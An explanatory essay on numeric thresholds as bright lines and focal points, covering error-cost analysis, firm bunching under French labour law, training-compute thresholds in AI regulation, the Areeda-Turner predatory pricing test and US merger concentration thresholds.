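# Numeric Thresholds as Bright Lines and Focal Points in AI Regulation

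## How numeric thresholds work in regulation

A numeric threshold is a stated number that, when crossed, changes what a rule requires or what a decision-maker does. A speed limit is a familiar example. Competition authorities use thresholds based on prices, market shares and turnover. Since 2023, lawmakers have also applied thresholds to artificial intelligence, mostly by counting the computations used to build a model. Large AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have put thresholds in their own safety policies, promising stronger safeguards when a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability. Lawyers call a threshold a bright line when crossing it settles the matter and leaves little to judgement.

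The number is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm the regulator cares about. For example, a road authority that wants fewer crashes limits speed because police can measure speed at the roadside but cannot measure how dangerous a particular driver is on a particular bend.

### Rules, standards and the cost of error

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards by when the content of the law is decided. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule because the legislature sets the limit in advance, while a ban on "unreasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as unreasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, since lawmakers must work out the right content before any case arises, but standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and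 for the judges who later review their conduct. This favours rules for conduct that many people engage in in much the same way, because the content of a rule is worked out once rather than in every case. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content a court will supply later.

He also separates this choice from the choice between simple and complex law. A lawmaker could write a rule with fifty variables, and a court could apply a standard by looking at one fact. Numeric thresholds are very simple rules, and much of the criticism they attract is about their simplicity rather than the fact that they are rules.

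Any proxy for harm will catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. A speed limit catches some drivers who endanger nobody because the road is empty and straight, and it misses some who keep within the limit but are drunk or half asleep. Lowering the limit catches more of the dangerous drivers but also more of the harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the regulator needs a proxy that tracks the harm more closely or a further review of individual cases.

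The error-cost test is the usual way to weigh a rule's mistakes. Baker (2015) explains in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* that, under this test, the best rule minimizes the total cost of false positives (condemning harmless conduct), false negatives (acquitting harmful conduct) and making decisions, which includes gathering information.

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the test. Suppose an authority faces 1,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, and each wrongful condemnation costs society 1 unit. Measuring the proxy costs 0.01 units per case. A full inquiry costs 0.2 units per case, misses 10 per cent of harmful cases and condemns 2 per cent of harmless ones. A high threshold misses 20 harmful cases and catches 90 harmless ones, while a low threshold misses 10 and catches 250. The authority can also run a full inquiry into each of the 340 cases above the low threshold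 instead of condemning them all.

| Method | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases condemned | Cost of deciding | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High line | 20 | 90 | 10 | 200 | 500 |
| Low line | 10 | 250 | 10 | 310 | 460 |
| Inquiry into every case | 10 | 18 | 200 | 268 | 418 |
| Low line, then inquiry | 19 | 5 | 78 | 178 | 463 |

If a miss causes a loss of 5 units, the low line followed by an inquiry has the lowest total loss. If a miss causes a loss of 20, inquiry into every case has the lowest total loss, and the combined method does slightly worse than the low line alone. The last two columns use the same cases and proxy and differ only in the loss from a miss, which someone has to guess in most fields.

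Competition law scholars have disagreed for decades about how to weigh false positives against false negatives. Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick introduced the framework to the field in a 1979 article on predatory pricing. In its best-known application, *The Limits of Antitrust*, Easterbrook (1985) argued that courts should fear false positives more, because markets tend to erode monopolies while mistaken precedents persist. Baker replies that the test itself is neutral, but that conservative writers have applied it using assumptions about markets and courts that overstate false positives and understate false negatives. Someone who thinks a single missed case could be a catastrophe will apply the same test with assumptions that give more weight to false negatives.

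The table also omits everyone who never comes before the authority, so a harsh line can look accurate because it deters the conduct it would have wrongly punished. Baker's example is a draconian penalty for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Nobody would park there, so no court would ever convict wrongly, and a count of errors in decided cases would be zero. But even a doctor on the way to save a life would not park there.

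### Four jobs for a number

How much harm a mistake does depends on the threshold's legal function. A threshold may mark a prohibition, so that a driver above the blood-alcohol limit commits an offence even if she was driving well. It may mark a safe harbour, where conduct counts as lawful without further inquiry, as when American courts reject a predatory pricing claim because the seller's price was above its costs. It may create a rebuttable presumption, which stands unless the party concerned disproves it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer may argue otherwise. Or it may be a filter that only selects cases for notification or closer scrutiny, as merger filing thresholds do.

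Catching many harmless cases is a serious objection to a prohibition but a fairly weak one to a filter. A harmless driver who breaks a speed limit bears the whole penalty, while the parties to a harmless merger above a filing limit bear only some paperwork and a wait. A regulator can therefore set a filter low, where it misses little, but would do a lot of damage by setting a prohibition at the same level. The two categories describe legal effect, though, and the difference can blur in practice. A filter is close to a prohibition if the inquiry takes a year and most deals collapse in the meantime.

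### Notches and bunching

A threshold often creates a notch, a jump in cost or duty at the line. In a simple model of how firms respond, a firm of size x earns a profit of P − k(x − x*)², where x* is the size it would prefer without regulation and k measures how quickly profit falls as the firm departs from that size. Any firm larger than T faces duties costing C.

A firm whose x* lies above T has two sensible choices. It can stay at x*, pay for the duties and earn P − C, or it can shrink to exactly T, escape the duties and earn P − k(x* − T)². Shrinking is more profitable when k(x* − T)² is less than C, that is, when x* lies between T and T + √(C/k).

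With T = 100, k = 0.01 and C = 4, the square root is 20, so every firm that prefers a size between 100 and 120 stops at 100. A firm that prefers 110 gives up 1 unit of profit to save 4. A firm that prefers 120 would give up exactly 4, so it is indifferent. A firm that prefers 125 would lose 6.25 by shrinking to 100, so it stays at 125 and pays the 4. An observer would see a cluster of firms at 100, which economists call bunching, then none between 100 and 120, and the usual spread of sizes above that.

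The range of firms that avoid the duties grows with the square root of C, so quadrupling the burden doubles the range. The range also grows as k falls, which matters more for gaming. k is high for a firm that must actually shrink, but it may be close to zero for a firm that need only alter a figure on a form. In that case, firms far above the line will report figures just below it.

Under French labour law, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, adopt a profit-sharing plan and report its labour contracts in detail every month. Collective dismissals also become more expensive. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number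 of firms normally declines in a regular pattern as size increases. In France, it is unusually high as size approaches 49 employees, drops sharply at 50 and resumes its regular decline only at about 59. Of firms with 49 employees, 12 per cent stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, which fits the idea that some of them would otherwise have grown.

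The model predicts no firms in a range just above 50 employees, while the real data show a dip there, with some firms remaining. Garicano and colleagues attribute this difference to measurement error and the time firms need to adjust.

The cost of the bunching to France is much less certain. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties act like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour and reduce GDP by 3.4 per cent if wages adjust only partly, or by 1.3 per cent if they adjust fully. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* instead estimates that the burden is mostly a one-off cost of about a year's salary, plus a payroll tax of only 0.04 per cent. It finds that abolishing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 per cent if the number of firms stayed fixed. Both studies find firms bunched at 49 employees, but they estimate the burden differently.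 The второй study fits the break in the firm-size distribution at the threshold, whereas Garicano and colleagues infer a lasting tax mainly from a shortfall of firms at every size above it. That shortfall is harder to attribute to one regulation than a spike at 49 is.

### What people call gaming

Critics of thresholds tend to use "gaming" for several different things. Under a rule that puts duties on any plant emitting more than 100 tonnes of a solvent a year, the owner of a plant above the line may fit a recovery unit and cut emissions to 95 tonnes. This reduces harm, as the lawmaker wanted, even if the plant now sits suspiciously close to the line. The owner may instead switch to an unlisted solvent that is just as toxic, which lowers the measured quantity but not the harm. Another owner may split the plant between two companies that emit 60 tonnes each, or report false figures.

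Sometimes the link between the measured quantity and the danger weakens without anyone trying to avoid the threshold. This is called proxy drift. Suppose the solvent's manufacturers change the recipe so that each tonne does twice the damage. The plant still emits 90 tonnes and still complies, but the threshold now permits much more harm.

These call for different remedies. A regulator can respond to a switch of solvents by widening the definition, and to splitting and false returns by adding up the emissions of related companies and sending inspectors. None of these measures helps against drift, which requires revising the number. A real reduction needs no remedy. A regulator cannot tell from a cluster of cases just under a threshold which of these is happening, and drift produces no cluster.

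In their study of French firms, Garicano and colleagues found that annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below the 50-employee threshold, and that investment per worker rose too. So some firms were getting more output from 49 people, and their headcount understated how large they had become. A group that wants 50 employees could also run two firms of 25. But the break in the distribution of firm sizes at 50 also appears among stand-alone firms, so splitting can't be the whole explanation. The break became less pronounced when the researchers combined subsidiaries into groups, so some groups may have restructured.

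They are sceptical about misreporting, pointing to heavy fines, prison sentences and 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees, but this evidence is indirect. The jump at 50 employees is less clear in a second dataset, built from records of individual workers. This could be because some firms under-declared their headcount to the tax office, or because the two datasets count people at different times.

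### Focal points

In the notch model, each firm acts without regard to what the others do. Numbers can also affect behavior through people's expectations of each other. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, described the mechanism in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City, with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a focal point. People converge on it because each expects the others to choose it, even if it has little else to recommend it.

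Simple and conspicuous options make the best focal points. Schelling argued that armies at war can keep to "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would leave each side guessing how much, where and against whom. Round numbers are also focal points. He remarked that a car dealer whose lowest price works out at $2,507.63 is practically begging the buyer to round it down to $2,500.

A published threshold gives everyone the same number to coordinate on, and its effect depends on who is trying to coordinate. Regulated parties may settle at the threshold. For example, sellers who may not lawfully discuss prices can each charge the legal maximum, expecting their rivals to do the same, so a price ceiling can help them collude.

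The same property helps people hold someone to a promise. Suppose a company has promised to stop work on any model that becomes "too dangerous", and an employee believes it has passed that point. Her colleagues may have understood the words differently, and if she objects alone she may lose her job. If the company had promised to stop at a stated score, and the score were public, she would know that the promise was broken and that her colleagues, the regulator and the newspapers knew it too. The score can serve this purpose even if it is a mediocre proxy for danger, but outsiders must be able to see the measurement and the company must not be able to dispute it easily. Otherwise, people who disagree about whether the model crossed the line cannot use the threshold to coordinate.

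### Training compute as a proxy

AI legislation has most often used training compute as its proxy. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal values (parameters) on data. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days, carry out about 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training text. A common type of language model needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so one with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about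 6 × 10^24 operations.

Lawmakers wanted to identify models with dangerous abilities, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer does know roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to secure the chips, and an outsider can check the claim against the hardware and running time. Models trained with more compute had also tended to be more capable, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold would exempt most small firms and universities. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the ease of identifying potentially dangerous systems in advance as the main reason AI laws use compute, but acknowledges that the identification is imperfect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses compute as an initial filter and considers other measures alongside it, including risk estimates, capability evaluations, and counts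 of parameters and data. Compute is an imperfect guide because two developers can use the same amount and get models of different ability if one has better data or algorithms. As those methods spread, it also takes less compute to reach a given level of ability.

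## The price-cost test for predatory pricing

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out a rival and then charging more. Competition law prohibits it because buyers can lose more from the later high prices than they gained from the early low ones. At the time, it looks like hard competition, because in both cases a firm cuts its prices, customers are pleased and a smaller firm struggles. If courts condemn too many price cuts, firms will keep prices high to avoid liability.

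Before 1975, American courts had no settled way of telling predatory price cuts from competitive ones. Judges condemned prices as "below cost" without explaining which cost they meant, or looked for predatory intent. Intent doesn't help much, because nearly every firm that cuts its prices hopes to take business from rivals. In *Utah Pie* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled against three national companies that had cut their pie prices in one local market. The plaintiff was a small local firm, but it held most of that market and was profitable and growing throughout the price war.

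Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner, two American antitrust lawyers, proposed a numeric test instead. Their 1975 article, *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, reprinted in Competition Policy International (2005), starts from the view that predation is rare. A predator must outlast its victim and then raise prices enough to earn back more than it lost, but high prices attract new competitors, and someone may buy the bankrupt rival's factory and reopen it. The economist John McGee had argued in 1958 that buying the rival would be cheaper than a price war. Basil Yamey, another economist, replied that buying out every newcomer will attract more who hope to be bought, while a price war may deter them.

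### From marginal cost to average variable cost

Fixed costs, such as property taxes and most management expenses, stay the same however much a firm produces. Variable costs, such as materials and fuel, rise with output. Average variable cost is total variable cost divided by the number of units produced. Average total cost also includes fixed costs and a normal return for investors. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit.

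Areeda and Turner treated marginal cost as the economically correct dividing line. A firm that sells a unit for less than it cost to make would be better off not making it, and society would be better off using the materials and labour elsewhere. They would therefore presume that a monopolist pricing below marginal cost is a predator, unless its price still covers average total cost. They would not accept the defence that the price was a promotion or only matched a competitor's.

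They would allow any price above average total cost, even one that a monopolist chose in order to keep others out. In their example, a monopolist would earn the most at $100 a unit, but that price would attract a newcomer, so it charges $90. The monopolist's average total cost is $80 and the newcomer's would be $91. The $90 price therefore excludes only a less efficient firm, and buyers pay $10 less per unit than they otherwise would.

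Prices between marginal cost and average total cost were harder to defend. Suppose a recession leaves a monopolist and an equally efficient but poorer rival with idle machines. If the monopolist drops its price to marginal cost, neither firm covers its overheads, and the rival may go bankrupt first. Areeda and Turner accepted this risk because, they argued, a higher price floor would also protect inefficient firms and would leave machines idle when buyers would pay the cost of running them.

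Business accounts rarely show the cost of producing the last unit, so Areeda and Turner used average variable cost as a stand-in. They finally proposed a bright-line rule under which courts would conclusively presume a price lawful if it was at or above the firm's reasonably anticipated average variable cost, and unlawful if it was below.

Using average variable cost in place of marginal cost can change the result. If a factory's average variable cost is $10 but the last few hundred units require overtime and cost $14 each, a price of $12 is lawful even though the firm loses money on those units. Areeda and Turner thought this error tolerable because it mostly arises when a factory is near capacity, and such a firm could not easily serve the customers it took from a rival.

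### How one cost item can reverse the verdict

The line is only as clear as the split between fixed and variable costs. In a hypothetical example, a dominant paint maker sells 10,000 tins a month at $12 each. A competitor has just entered the market, and the paint maker is running a large advertising campaign.

| Cost item | Monthly cost | Variable cost per tin, campaign counted as fixed | Variable cost per tin, campaign counted as variable |
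|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | $70,000 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Labour and power | $30,000 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Advertising campaign | $25,000 | – | $2.50 |
| Rent, management and return on capital | $40,000 | – | – |
| Average variable cost | | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| Verdict at a price of $12 | | Lawful | Unlawful |

The paint maker has spent the same money and charged the same price in both columns. Its average total cost is $16.50 either way.

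Areeda and Turner generally relied on the firm's own books, counting a cost as variable if the firm charged it as a direct expense and as fixed if the firm treated it as an investment. They doubted that a firm would distort its accounts over several years to prepare for a lawsuit, and would make any firm with unusual accounts explain them. This approach is reasonable for wages and materials, but a large one-off campaign has no accounting history. For such a campaign, they proposed that a court presume all the extra spending was variable if the campaign began when a competitor arrived and ended when it left. They admitted that they were not wholly satisfied with this presumption, which brings back some of the judgement about motive that the test was supposed to remove.

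Whether a cost counts as variable also depends on the period the court considers. A firm cannot change its rent this week, but over ten years it can move or close the factory, so nearly every cost is variable over a long enough period.

### What courts did with the test

Richard Schmalensee, who edited the 2005 reprint, credits the article with starting a rise in scepticism about predatory pricing claims among courts and academics. He adds that many economists thought the scepticism had gone too far.

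The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, a cigarette maker, had introduced generic cigarettes in 1980 at a list price about 30 per cent below branded ones. By 1984 generics had 4 per cent of the market, and Brown & Williamson entered with a lower net price, according to the Court's summary of the case. Areeda, arguing for Liggett, told the Court that Brown & Williamson's rebates to wholesalers had brought its net prices below average variable cost.

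Liggett lost. Under *Brooke Group*, a plaintiff must prove both that prices were below an appropriate measure of cost and that the defendant had a prospect of later recouping its losses through higher prices. The ruling made the original test more favourable to defendants, because a price below the line is no longer enough to establish liability, while a price above it still defeats the claim.

The Court did not settle which measure of cost to use. Kobayashi (2009), in *Are Administrable Bright Line Rules Underutilized in Section 2 Analyses?*, calls this the rule's Achilles heel. In 2008 the US Department of Justice favoured average avoidable cost, which counts the costs a firm would have avoided by not producing the extra output, including any product-specific fixed costs it could still recover. On that measure, the cost of the paint maker's campaign might count against the firm even if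 its accountants had labelled that cost fixed.

European law uses two cost thresholds. In *AKZO Chemie BV v Commission* (1991), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant firm abuses its position if it prices below average variable cost to eliminate a competitor, because it has no other interest in making such sales. Between average variable cost and average total cost, the price is abusive only if the authority can show a plan to eliminate a competitor. If the cost of the paint maker's campaign counts as fixed, its $12 price falls in this middle zone. An American court using the average variable cost test would then dismiss the claim, while a European court would examine the firm's internal documents for evidence of such a plan. Alberto Heimler of the Italian Competition Authority notes in Competition Policy International that the Court presumed recoupment in *AKZO* without requiring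 separate proof.

American plaintiffs have since lost cases in which the pricing plainly hurt them. *Hunting Unicorns* (Edlin, Roux and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the only supplier of a plywood filler drove out a cheaper newcomer with large discounts. The newcomer's claim failed because the appeals court thought the discounted prices might still have exceeded the supplier's costs. Losses like this don't by themselves count against the test, since a court applying it correctly will often reject claims from firms that competition has hurt.

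### Excluding a rival with prices above cost

The main objection to the test is that a dominant firm with lower costs than its rivals can drive them out without selling at a loss. In the 1990s, American Airlines generally charged high fares on routes to and from its hub at Dallas–Fort Worth. When low-fare airlines entered, it cut fares and added flights. After they left, it generally reduced flights and raised fares to roughly their old level. The hub let American serve each route at a lower cost than its competitors, so it could undercut them and still cover its costs.

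The Department of Justice sued American and lost on appeal in 2003. The government argued in part that when American moved a plane from a profitable route to a contested one, the profit it gave up on the old route was a cost of serving the new one. Suppose the plane had earned a profit of $20,000 a day on its old route. On the contested route it brings in $50,000 a day in fares and costs $40,000 to fly. It makes $10,000 a day if only flight costs count, but loses $10,000 a day if the forgone profit counts too. The court refused to count the forgone profit as a cost. Two years later, as Kobayashi points out, a different appeals court accepted forgone revenues as a cost in a case against Northwest Airlines.

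Economists have proposed rules that avoid measuring cost. William Baumol suggested in 1979 that a dominant firm that cuts its price to fight off a newcomer should not be allowed to raise it again after the newcomer leaves. Aaron Edlin proposed in 2002 that a dominant firm should not be allowed to make deep price cuts after a newcomer arrives, and suggested a limit of 20 per cent. A monopolist charging $100 could then go no lower than $80 while the restriction lasted. It might therefore charge less from the start, so that it could go lower later.

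Areeda and Turner had considered similar rules in 1975 and rejected them. They conceded that a temporary price cut can preserve a monopoly without giving buyers any lasting benefit. But they argued that if the law banned later increases, courts would have to adjust the permitted price whenever wages, material costs or demand changed, and monopolists might stop cutting prices. They also argued that a rule against undercutting a newcomer would need a time limit and would encourage inefficient firms to enter the market.

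### A laboratory comparison

No authority was applying Baumol's or Edlin's rule, so field data could not show how firms would respond. Earlier laboratory work was of limited help because it dealt with below-cost pricing, which researchers had trouble producing. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) report that Isaac and Smith found no predation in 1985, even under conditions that strongly favoured it, but that Harrison found some in 1988 in an experiment with several markets.

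Edlin and colleagues built an experimental market in which the dominant firm could undercut its rival without selling at a loss. They recruited 228 students at the University of Hamburg and paired them as an incumbent and a potential entrant for seven rounds, changing the pairs and roles each time. Each round had four periods, and only the incumbent could sell in the first. Buyers wanted 80 − p units at a price of p and bought from the cheaper firm. Each unit cost the incumbent 20 to make and the entrant 30. A firm paid 250 for each period it took part in the market and received 50 for each period it stayed out.

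Without competition, the incumbent earns the most by charging 50. At that price, it sells 30 units at a margin of 30 each and makes a profit of 650 after the cost of being in the market. If an entrant appears, the incumbent can drop its price to 30, sell 50 units at a margin of 10 each, and still make a profit of 250. Entry is worthwhile only if the entrant can charge about 37 or more, so any price the incumbent sets at or below 37 is exclusionary.

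Each student played under one of four regimes. One had no restrictions, and another banned a dominant firm from responding to entry by pricing below its own cost, like the rule in *Brooke Group* but without the recoupment requirement. The other two used Baumol's rule and Edlin's 20 per cent limit.

| Regime | Average price before entry | Entrants joining in period 2 | Exclusionary prices when both firms competed | Periods with two firms, rounds 5–7 |
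|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 49.6 | 52% | 75% | 18% |
| No pricing below cost | 49.1 | 45% | 69% | 12% |
| Baumol's rule | 50.0 | 61% | 66% | 21% |
| Edlin's rule | 46.2 | 73% | 50% | 28% |

The ban on below-cost pricing made almost no difference. Even without restrictions, no incumbent responded to entry by pricing below its own cost, yet entrants facing an incumbent lost an average of 235 per period. Over the seven rounds without restrictions, the share of rivals that entered fell from 96 to 42 per cent.

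Edlin's rule led more incumbents to charge lower prices before anyone entered. An incumbent charging 50 could drop only to 40 after entry, so an entrant could charge 39 and make 119 in its first period, more than the 50 it got for staying out. An incumbent charging 46 could drop to 37 and make entry unprofitable. The share of incumbents charging 46 or less before entry rose from 33 per cent in the first four rounds to 59 per cent in the last three. They were adapting to the rule so that they could still keep entrants out, but this wasn't harmful gaming, because buyers paid less in the meantime. When the rule did not restrict them, incumbents set exclusionary prices 88 per cent of the time.

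Under Baumol's rule, incumbents did not change their opening prices, but the average price after a rival's exit was 39 instead of about 50. Nearly all the firms subject to the cap charged exactly the maximum.

Buyers gained from both rules. In the last three rounds, consumer surplus (the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay) averaged 697 a period under Edlin's rule, 664 under Baumol's and 565 across the other two regimes. But total welfare, which also counts the firms' earnings, was lowest under Edlin's rule and about the same in the other three regimes. Many incumbents kept charging 50, which attracted entrants who had higher costs and also had to pay the fixed cost of taking part. Areeda and Turner had warned about this kind of inefficient entry.

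The experiment is good evidence that prices above cost can keep competitors out and that a ban on below-cost pricing does not prevent this. It is weaker evidence for adopting either alternative, because everyone knew both firms' costs, the products were identical, and the software recorded exactly when a rival entered and what each firm charged.

### The case for keeping the cost test

Defenders of the test mostly accept that above-cost pricing can sometimes do harm. They argue that courts cannot reliably identify the harmful cases, and that firms need to know in advance which price cuts are safe. Kobayashi argues that there is still little conclusive evidence on how often predation happens or succeeds, and that a workable rule would still have benefits even if predation were more common than the Supreme Court had assumed. He would also leave forgone profits out of the calculation to keep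 the rule workable, even if including them would be better economics.

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, made a related argument in *Barry Wright* (1983). He argued that a price cut benefits buyers now, while the benefits of protecting a competitor are speculative, so antitrust law should rarely give up such "birds in hand". The experiment partly supports him. When two firms were competing, prices were higher under Edlin's and Baumol's rules than under the others, because incumbents competed less aggressively. Edlin and colleagues reply that buyers get a price war only if a second firm enters the market, and in the experiment two firms competed more often under both rules.

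The price-cost test is more predictable for some firms than for others. A manufacturer with one product and steady costs can work out its average variable cost before it sets a price, but an airline with thousands of fares, shared crews and connecting passengers cannot do so with much confidence. The airline would also struggle to tell whether its fares on a route had fallen by 20 per cent, especially if it had also changed the service. Edlin's rule does not require measuring cost, but a court would still need to identify the price and the moment of entry, and decide how long the restriction should last.

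Firms that sell several products can also change the test's result by moving a discount from one product to another. Caves and Singer (2015), in *On the Utility of Surrogates for Rule of Reason Cases*, discuss a version of the cost test that an American appeal court adopted in 2007 for products sold together. In their example, a monopolist sells product A for $10 and product B for $5, which is what B costs to make. If it offers both for $14, the court attributes the whole discount to B, finds that B's price is $4 and condemns an offer that saves buyers a dollar. If the monopolist instead raises A to $12 and sells the pair for $17, B's price is $5 and the offer passes, although buyers of both now pay $2 more than they did originally. Caves and Singer would use such tests only to raise or lower the likelihood of a violation, and would let either side prove that the result is wrong. That might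 catch the $17 offer, but it would give up much of the certainty that Kobayashi values in the rule.

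## Concentration and filing thresholds in merger control

Merger authorities usually have to predict how two firms will behave once they combine, whereas a court applying the price-cost test can look at prices a firm has already charged. The Clayton Act, the main American merger statute, prohibits acquisitions that may "substantially" lessen competition. This standard gives companies little idea which deals they can safely make. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement, use two kinds of threshold. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it exceeds certain thresholds for market share or for an index calculated from market shares. Other thresholds, set in dollars, determine whether companies must notify the agencies before they merge.

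### Presuming harm from market shares

The Supreme Court supplied the first number in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The second- and third-largest banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge, which would have given them at least 30 per cent of the local market and raised the combined share of the two largest banks from 44 to 59 per cent. The Court held that a judge must block a merger that produces a firm with an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless the evidence clearly shows that the merger will not harm competition. The Court declined to name the smallest share that would count as undue, but 30 per cent was clearly enough.

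This spares the government from having to prove how the merged bank would treat its customers, which nobody can observe in advance. The merging companies can still rebut the presumption. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the Court let a merger of coal producers stand despite market shares that suggested harm to competition. The acquired company had already committed most of its usable reserves under long-term contracts, so it could not compete for much new business.

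One firm's share also doesn't show how the rest of the market is divided. A firm with 30 per cent may face a single rival with 70 per cent, or seventy rivals with 1 per cent each. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. It is close to zero when there are many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Four equal firms give an index of 2,500, and five give 2,000. When firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which equals 2ab.

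Economic theory gives some support for squaring the shares. In a standard model where firms sell identical products and each chooses how much to produce, the average margin (price minus marginal cost, as a fraction of price, weighted by market share) equals H/ε. H is the index divided by 10,000, and ε is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is 1.5, an index of 1,850 implies an average margin of about 12 per cent, and an index of 2,050 implies about 14 per cent. But a merged firm in this model would cut its output, so its share would be smaller than the two firms' combined share before the merger. And where products differ, the index doesn't show whether the merging firms are each other's closest competitors, which may matter more than overall concentration.

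The DOJ adopted the index in its 1982 merger guidelines, in which it told companies when it was likely to challenge a deal. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, but judges often rely on them. The agencies have since raised the main thresholds and then lowered them.

| Guidelines | Level after the merger | Increase in the index | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Index above 1,800 | 100 or more | DOJ likely to challenge |
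| 2010 | Index above 2,500 | More than 200 | Agencies presume harm |
| 2023 | Index above 1,800 | More than 100 | Agencies presume harm |
| 2023 | Merged firm's share above 30% | More than 100 | Agencies presume harm |

Suppose six firms have market shares of 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 per cent. The index is 625 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100, or 1,850. If the two smallest firms merge, it rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, to 2,050. The agencies presume that this merger is harmful under the 2023 guidelines, but did not under the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold at 2,500. In 2010 it fell in a middle zone where a merger could still raise serious concerns, but the agencies had to make their case without a presumption. A 1992 revision had kept the figure of 1,800, so the agencies would have presumed the same merger harmful in 2009 and 2024, but not in 2011.

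In 2010, the agencies raised the thresholds to match their practice, since they had seldom challenged mergers near the old ones. Before then, a company that took the published thresholds literally might have dropped a deal that the agencies would have allowed.

The 30 per cent threshold in the 2023 guidelines can apply even where the index is low. If a firm with 26 per cent of the market buys one with 5 per cent and all their rivals are tiny, the index after the merger is only about 1,000. But the merged firm has 31 per cent and the index has risen by 260, so the agencies presume harm. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and FTC Issue Draft Merger Guidelines* (2023) noted that the draft's threshold could reach less concentrated industries.

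Congressional Research Service (2024) saw the revision as a sign of more aggressive enforcement, and some lawyers expected the next administration to withdraw it. But in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to staff, FTC chairman Ferguson (2025) said the 2023 version remained in effect. He argued that it mostly restated earlier guidelines and case law, and that businesses cannot plan around guidelines that might not outlast the next election. On the first point, the 1,800 threshold matches the guidelines in force before 2010 but not those of 2010. The second argument would hold even if 1,800 were a mediocre choice, because firms and courts can use a threshold they expect to last.

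The DOJ's acting antitrust head issued a parallel memo, *Use of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Assefi, 2025), the same day. The guidelines were still in use in autumn 2026. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter, treats them as the current source of the rules on buying a failing competitor.

### The 5 per cent test

All these figures depend on which sales the agencies count. Since 1982, the agencies have defined a market by starting with a small group of products and asking whether a single firm that controlled all of them could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5 per cent. If too many buyers would switch to something else, the group is too narrow, so the agencies add the closest substitute and ask again.

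Suppose a loaf of rye bread sells for $4.00 and costs $2.40 to make, leaving a margin of $1.60. A 5 per cent price increase adds 20 cents, which raises the margin to $1.80. The imagined monopolist breaks even if it loses about 11 per cent of its sales (1 − 1.60/1.80). If the increase would drive away 8 per cent of sales, rye bread is a market of its own, but if it would drive away 15 per cent, the agencies must also include other bread.

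The 5 per cent figure is a convention. With a 10 per cent price increase, the monopolist could lose up to 20 per cent of its sales without reducing its profit, but more buyers would also switch, so the test might lead to a different market definition.

Now suppose the six firms in the earlier example are bakeries with total sales of $100 million. The two smallest sell only rye, $10 million each, and one of the others sells $5 million of rye. Ten supermarket chains also bake bread in their stores and sell $10 million of it each. The same merger then gives three different results, depending on how the market is defined.

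| Market | Shares of the merging firms | Index before | Increase | Presumed harm in 2010 | Presumed harm in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged rye bread | 40% and 40% | 3,600 | 3,200 | Yes | Yes |
| All packaged bread | 10% and 10% | 1,850 | 200 | No | Yes |
| Packaged and in-store bread | 5% and 5% | 713 | 50 | No | No |

Changing the market definition affects the result much more than changing the guidelines does. The lines at 1,800 and 2,500 look precise, but companies that want to merge will argue for the market definition in the bottom row, and the agencies for the one in the top row. Both sides rely on estimates of how many buyers would switch, drawn from surveys, sales data and the companies' internal documents.

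The test can also mislead when prices are already high. A monopolist charging its most profitable price would earn less by raising it further, so the test would include in the market poor substitutes that buyers turn to only because the price is so high. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court treated other wrapping materials as competitors of du Pont's cellophane. This matters less for mergers, where the agencies mainly want to know whether prices will rise from their present level.

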